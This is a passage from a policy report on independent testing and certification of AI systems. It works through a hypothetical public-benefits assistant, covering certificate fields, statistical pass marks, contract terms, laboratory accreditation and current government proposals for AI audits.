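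*Frontier AI auditing* proposes a similar scale for audits of AI companies. Its four AI Assurance Levels indicate how much confidence a reader can place in an audit's findings. It recommends the first level as a baseline and the second as a near-term goal for leading developers. A buyer could similarly print the level of evidence on the front of a certificate, so that readers don't mistake a desk review for a field test.

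### A law that covered too little

Evidence rules achieve little if they cover too few products or too few kinds of failure. A 2021 New York City law shows both problems. It requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an annual independent bias audit and publish a summary. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

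The city's rules cover a tool only if its score is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or is used to overrule a conclusion that people reached another way. An employer can therefore decide that its recruiters have enough say for the law not to apply. Researchers looked for audits from 391 employers and found only 18. They couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law and how many it didn't cover.

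The audit mainly compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. It doesn't check whether the tool picks people who can do the job or whether it treats disabled applicants fairly. The law also doesn't define a failing result, so an employer could publish a poor one and keep using the tool.

The benefits agency could make the same mistake by requiring evidence only for software that "decides" claims. Vendors would then describe all their software's output as advice. A better rule would cover any system whose output reaches a claimant or a claimant's file, and the agency would use the table to decide how much evidence to require.

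### What a certificate should state

Release 3.2 of the assistant missed its requirement in the field. Suppose the vendor improves it and release 3.3 passes the gate, gets a provisional approval and does better with the public. Its certificate could read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Release 3.3, with the model, host, standing instructions, search index and filters delivered on 1 September |
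| Use | Answering questions in English about housing, disability and unemployment benefits, but not deciding claims |
| Users | Members of the public on the agency's website, with no caseworker checking the answers |
| Claim | A trained caseworker would send at least 95% of the answers without correction |
| Methods | 400 new questions run by an outside laboratory; 40 hours of red teaming; 1,000 random live answers from October to December, divided among eight caseworkers |
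| Field result | 974 of 1,000 acceptable, or 97.4% (95% interval 95.7% to 99.1%) |
| Serious failures | None seen in the live answers, so a rate of up to 0.3% remains possible |
| Agreement between graders | On 200 answers graded twice, both caseworkers accepted 192, both rejected 3 and they split on 5 |
| Limits on the testing | The laboratory couldn't inspect the model's training data |
| Expiry | 31 December next year |
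| Full retest | New model or new host |
| Partial retest | New instructions, filters or search index; any change in benefit rules |
| Suspension | 32 unacceptable answers out of 400 in a month, 75 out of 1,200 in a quarter, or one serious failure |

The pass mark should be on the certificate too, along with the reasoning behind it. With 1,000 answers and eight caseworkers, and the differences in strictness from the earlier pilot, the standard error for an assistant exactly at 95% is

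$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{1000} + \frac{0.0004}{8}} \approx 0.0099$$

or about 1 percentage point. To keep the chance of passing such an assistant to about 5%, the agency adds 1.645 standard errors to 95% and gets 96.6%, or 967 answers out of 1,000. An assistant with a true figure of 98% would pass about 95% of the time, but one at 97% only about 65% of the time. If that many false fails are unacceptable, the agency needs more graders and more answers, and shouldn't simply lower the mark.

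If the entry on serious failures reads "up to 0.3%", that could mean 60 dangerous answers a month for a system that handles 20,000 questions in that time. Vendors may object to the entry because it looks bad beside a clean result.

The entry on limits follows a draft US bill, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Under the bill, an assessor's report would have to describe any material restriction on the assessor's access, and a named senior official would sign to confirm that the report leaves out nothing material. A buyer can require both now, whether or not the bill passes.

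### Matching terms in the contract

A certificate tells the agency when its evidence has expired, but only a contract can make the vendor do something about it. The main terms for the benefits assistant could be:

1. For the first three months, the assistant serves at most a quarter of visitors and the agency pays half the fee. It pays the rest if caseworkers accept at least 967 of 1,000 random live answers. If the agency hasn't finished grading a month later, the approval lapses but the vendor gets its full fee.
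2. The vendor gives 30 days' notice before changing the model, its host or settings, the standing instructions, the search component or the filters. It can make an urgent security fix at once, and reports it within a day.
3. No change reaches the public until it has passed the retest that the certificate lists for it. The vendor pays for retests after its own changes, and the agency pays for those that follow a change in benefit rules.
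4. The agency and its laboratory can test the assistant through the public website at any time, without notice. The vendor doesn't train on their questions, tune the product to them or return stored answers.
5. Every system that handles a conversation records the same reference number. The vendor keeps the records for two years and supplies them within five working days.
6. The agency switches the assistant off, and staff take over, when a result reaches one of the certificate's suspension levels.
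7. If the vendor learns of anything that makes the certificate inaccurate, it tells the agency within seven days.
8. The agency repays claimants who lost money because of a wrong answer, then recovers the cost from the vendor, unless the agency had supplied the wrong rule.
9. The agency can publish every test result. It can end the contract without penalty after two failed retests.

The two numerical suspension levels catch different problems. An assistant that is exactly at 95% would reach 32 bad answers in fewer than 1% of months, while one that has slipped to 90% would reach it about 92% of the time. A slip to 93% would trigger the monthly limit only about a quarter of the time, but would trigger the quarterly one about 86% of the time. (These figures leave out differences in strictness between caseworkers, so the agency should keep the same team of graders where it can.)

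The seven-day rule also comes from the draft bill, which would give assessors a week to report that an earlier finding no longer holds. It matters most for unannounced changes to the model. A vendor that rents its model may not itself get 30 days' notice of a change, but it could pay for a version that stays the same. If it can't, the agency should rerun its private question set more often and charge the vendor for the work.

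### Who may test

ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for competent testing laboratories, requires them to validate their methods, estimate the uncertainty of their results and, when they report a pass or a fail, document the decision rule they used. ISO/IEC 17065 is the international standard for bodies that certify products. Whoever decides on the certificate must not have carried out the evaluation, and the body can't certify a product that it helped to design. A national accreditation body checks that an organisation meets the relevant standard and lists the tests or certificates that its accreditation covers. A buyer should read that list, because a laboratory can be accredited for testing network equipment and have no experience of grading advice.

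Few AI assessors have got this far. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025) called AI assurance fragmented and largely ad hoc. *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the UK science ministry DSIT, found that certificates of competence in AI assurance existed, but that none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. UKAS has been developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard for AI, but the certificates those bodies issue won't cover the assistant itself.

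Proficiency tests can show whether a laboratory gets the right answer. An organiser could send several laboratories the same 400 saved answers, with known errors planted in some, and count how many each one misses. The organiser could then give all of them access to the same frozen assistant and compare their scores. The usual measure is

$$z = \frac{x - x_{\text{ref}}}{\sigma}$$

where $x$ is the laboratory's score, $x_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference value and $\sigma$ is the spread that the organiser considers acceptable. By convention, a $z$ beyond 2 in either direction is a warning and one beyond 3 requires an investigation. In the three-country exercise on school mathematics, Singapore's first score was 89.9% and the other two averaged 95.6%. With an acceptable spread of one point, that gives a $z$ of −5.7, which would have exposed the faulty procedure at once.

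Even if several laboratories get the same result using the vendor's method, the method may still be invalid. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for leading AI developers, points out that outside assessors can also use a different method to check whether a safety conclusion still holds. The agency should ask its laboratory to rerun the vendor's test and to run a new test of its own.

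Whoever pays the tester has some influence over the result. If vendors choose and pay their own laboratories, lenient laboratories will get more business. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each job. The draft bill would license assessors and make them disclose their funding, but each developer would still hire its own. An assessor would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to control catastrophic risks acceptably. This penalty would strongly discourage false passes, but an assessor might also fail sound products to protect itself.

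A public buyer can avoid most of this by choosing and paying the laboratory itself. The officials who chose the assistant will still want it to pass, so the laboratory should report to someone outside the project, such as the agency's internal auditor.

Access is the other common obstacle. DSIT lists what assessors may need, including training data, the model's parameters, records of changes and management documents. Technical arrangements can ease companies' worries about revealing trade secrets and assessors' worries about revealing their questions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which, according to Google DeepMind staff, Google can't see the evaluator's test prompts. Such an arrangement would keep the private question set for the benefits assistant secret even though the model runs on someone else's servers. Most of the agency's tests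 need no inside access, only the public website and good records.

### What governments have drafted so far

The closest official work to the agency's problem is an agreement between the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the US federal government, and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST announced on 18 March that they will write guidelines for assessing AI systems before deployment and build tools for measuring performance afterwards (*CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science*, 2026). GSA adds that CAISI will help it select and interpret benchmarks and test systems in real federal workflows, and that other agencies will get checklists. The plan therefore combines expert and field evidence, but neither announcement sets a pass mark or specifies how much field evidence an agency needs.

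In August, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) invited comments until 6 October on a draft method for building a custom assessment in four stages. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) An organisation first decides what it wants to know, then picks "events" and "tools" that produce data on "blocks", which relate to the concepts it wants to measure. The benefits agency might choose a red-team session and a month of silent running as events, an automated grader as a tool, and wrong amounts and missing exceptions as blocks. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this approach with one-size-fits-all tests. Because the method is flexible, two agencies may build assessments too different to compare.

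The UK has started with professional standards for the people who assess AI systems, backed by an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. Its roadmap leaves certification of AI products out of scope. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), a consortium launched in June will spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a list of the information assessors need. Professional certification would come later, probably beginning with auditors.

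Germany's Federal Office for Information Security published a draft audit framework called A5 in July. According to *A5* (2026), by the security consultancy usd, the framework's first criteria are a baseline for any AI technology or application. The audit method follows the office's existing cloud services scheme and ISAE 3000, an international standard for auditors' opinions on whether something meets stated criteria. A baseline for every application can't include a failure rate for benefits advice, so a buyer would have to add one.

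*ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (DIN, 2026) is a draft international framework for people who design conformity assessment schemes for AI. DIN, the German standards body, took comments on it until 3 November. The draft may eventually make national schemes easier to recognise abroad, but it is guidance for writing schemes, not a scheme itself.

Recent US proposals for independent assessors mostly concern the developers of the largest models. Illinois has gone furthest, requiring developers of such models with revenue above $500 million to have a yearly independent audit from January 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor will check whether the developer has substantially complied with the state's safety law, which concerns disasters such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The developer must publish a redacted report, and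 fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The draft bill in Congress would require audits twice a year. In July, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that members had introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill based on the draft. By 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

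The White House has relied on voluntary commitments. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported an accord on 29 September that included independent audits. In early December the six signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, but Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who may do the work or what independence means, and that customers may mistake a favourable but narrow report for a general endorsement. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the New York law shows that the worry about scope is reasonable.

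The benefits agency would not learn from any of these audits how often its assistant gives acceptable answers, but it could still use them to help judge the company that supplies the model.

### The case for lighter rules

A public buyer has good reasons to prefer one standard test. Every bidder faces the same questions, and a losing bidder can check the marking. The result of a field trial depends partly on who used the system during the trial, so a vendor that loses a contract over it can spend months disputing whether those users were typical. A standard test is also cheap, and car crash ratings show that such tests can save lives.

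This argument is persuasive for ranking bidders, and the agency should use a standard test to make its shortlist. The argument is weaker for checking a 95% requirement. With a 95% pass mark, the three-country exercise would have produced different verdicts on the same model, so vendors can dispute a standard test too. A standard test can also create more work than it saves. Grading 1,000 live answers takes about 33 hours at two minutes each. If a standard test passes an assistant that scores only 92% on live answers, the assistant will give 600 more bad answers a month than the requirement allows. If each takes 20 minutes to correct, that adds 200 hours of work a month.

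Supporters of certifying the developer's processes argue that the product changes too fast for a certificate to stay current. A vendor may update its assistant every week, so a certificate for release 3.3 may describe software the vendor has already replaced. A certificate for how the vendor tests, approves and reverses updates would cover every update. An auditor can also find problems that no test of outputs would reveal, such as a company that lets engineers skip its safety checks before a deadline.

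Good processes don't guarantee a good product. Littlewood and Strigini showed that even a perfect record on earlier products leaves some doubt about the next one, and in 2025 Anthropic's evaluations missed faults that users noticed. Evidence about processes works better alongside evidence about outcomes, and *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) offers a rubric that grades both. The agency could let a vendor with well-audited change control run its own partial retests, while keeping the full retest for a new model and the monthly audit of live answers. When failures are too rare to measure, most of the available evidence may be about processes and design.

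Heavier rules also favour large firms. If the full set of tests costs $50,000, that is 1% of a $5 million contract but half of a $100,000 one. DSIT cites a survey of security certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme. The survey found that approval took six months to a year on average and that many firms did not seek certification because of the cost. Delay hurts the public as well. If phone staff give acceptable answers 91% of the time and the assistant would give them 96% of the time, claimants would get about 1,000 fewer acceptable answers for every month of waiting.

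Provisional approval partly addresses this, because some claimants get the assistant while the evidence comes in. The agency can also pay for the field test and share its question set and rubric with other agencies, so that a small vendor doesn't bear the whole cost. *Congressional Briefing*, from Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, reports panellists' view that outside testing speeds up adoption and that assessors already exist. But they also called the field badly under-resourced, which suggests that a strict rule introduced now would create a queue for testing. A regulator could begin with the highest-stakes products and extend the rule as laboratories gain accreditation.

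The hardest objection to answer is that certification is premature. DSIT warns that certifying assurance processes now could imply a consensus that doesn't exist, and that a certificate stays fixed while best practice changes. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still difficult to build evaluations that measure what assessors intend. Certification based on a weak evaluation may be worse than none, because buyers who would have run their own checks may skip them.

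The objection is right about certificates that call a general-purpose assistant "safe" or "trustworthy", because those words cover too many uses to test. A certificate that covers one release, three benefits and one website is much easier to support with measurements, and it states its uncertainty and expiry date. The agency has to accept or refuse the assistant without waiting for the science to mature. A regulator can instead publish test results with their intervals and withhold the certificate until it finds two laboratories that give the same product the same verdict.
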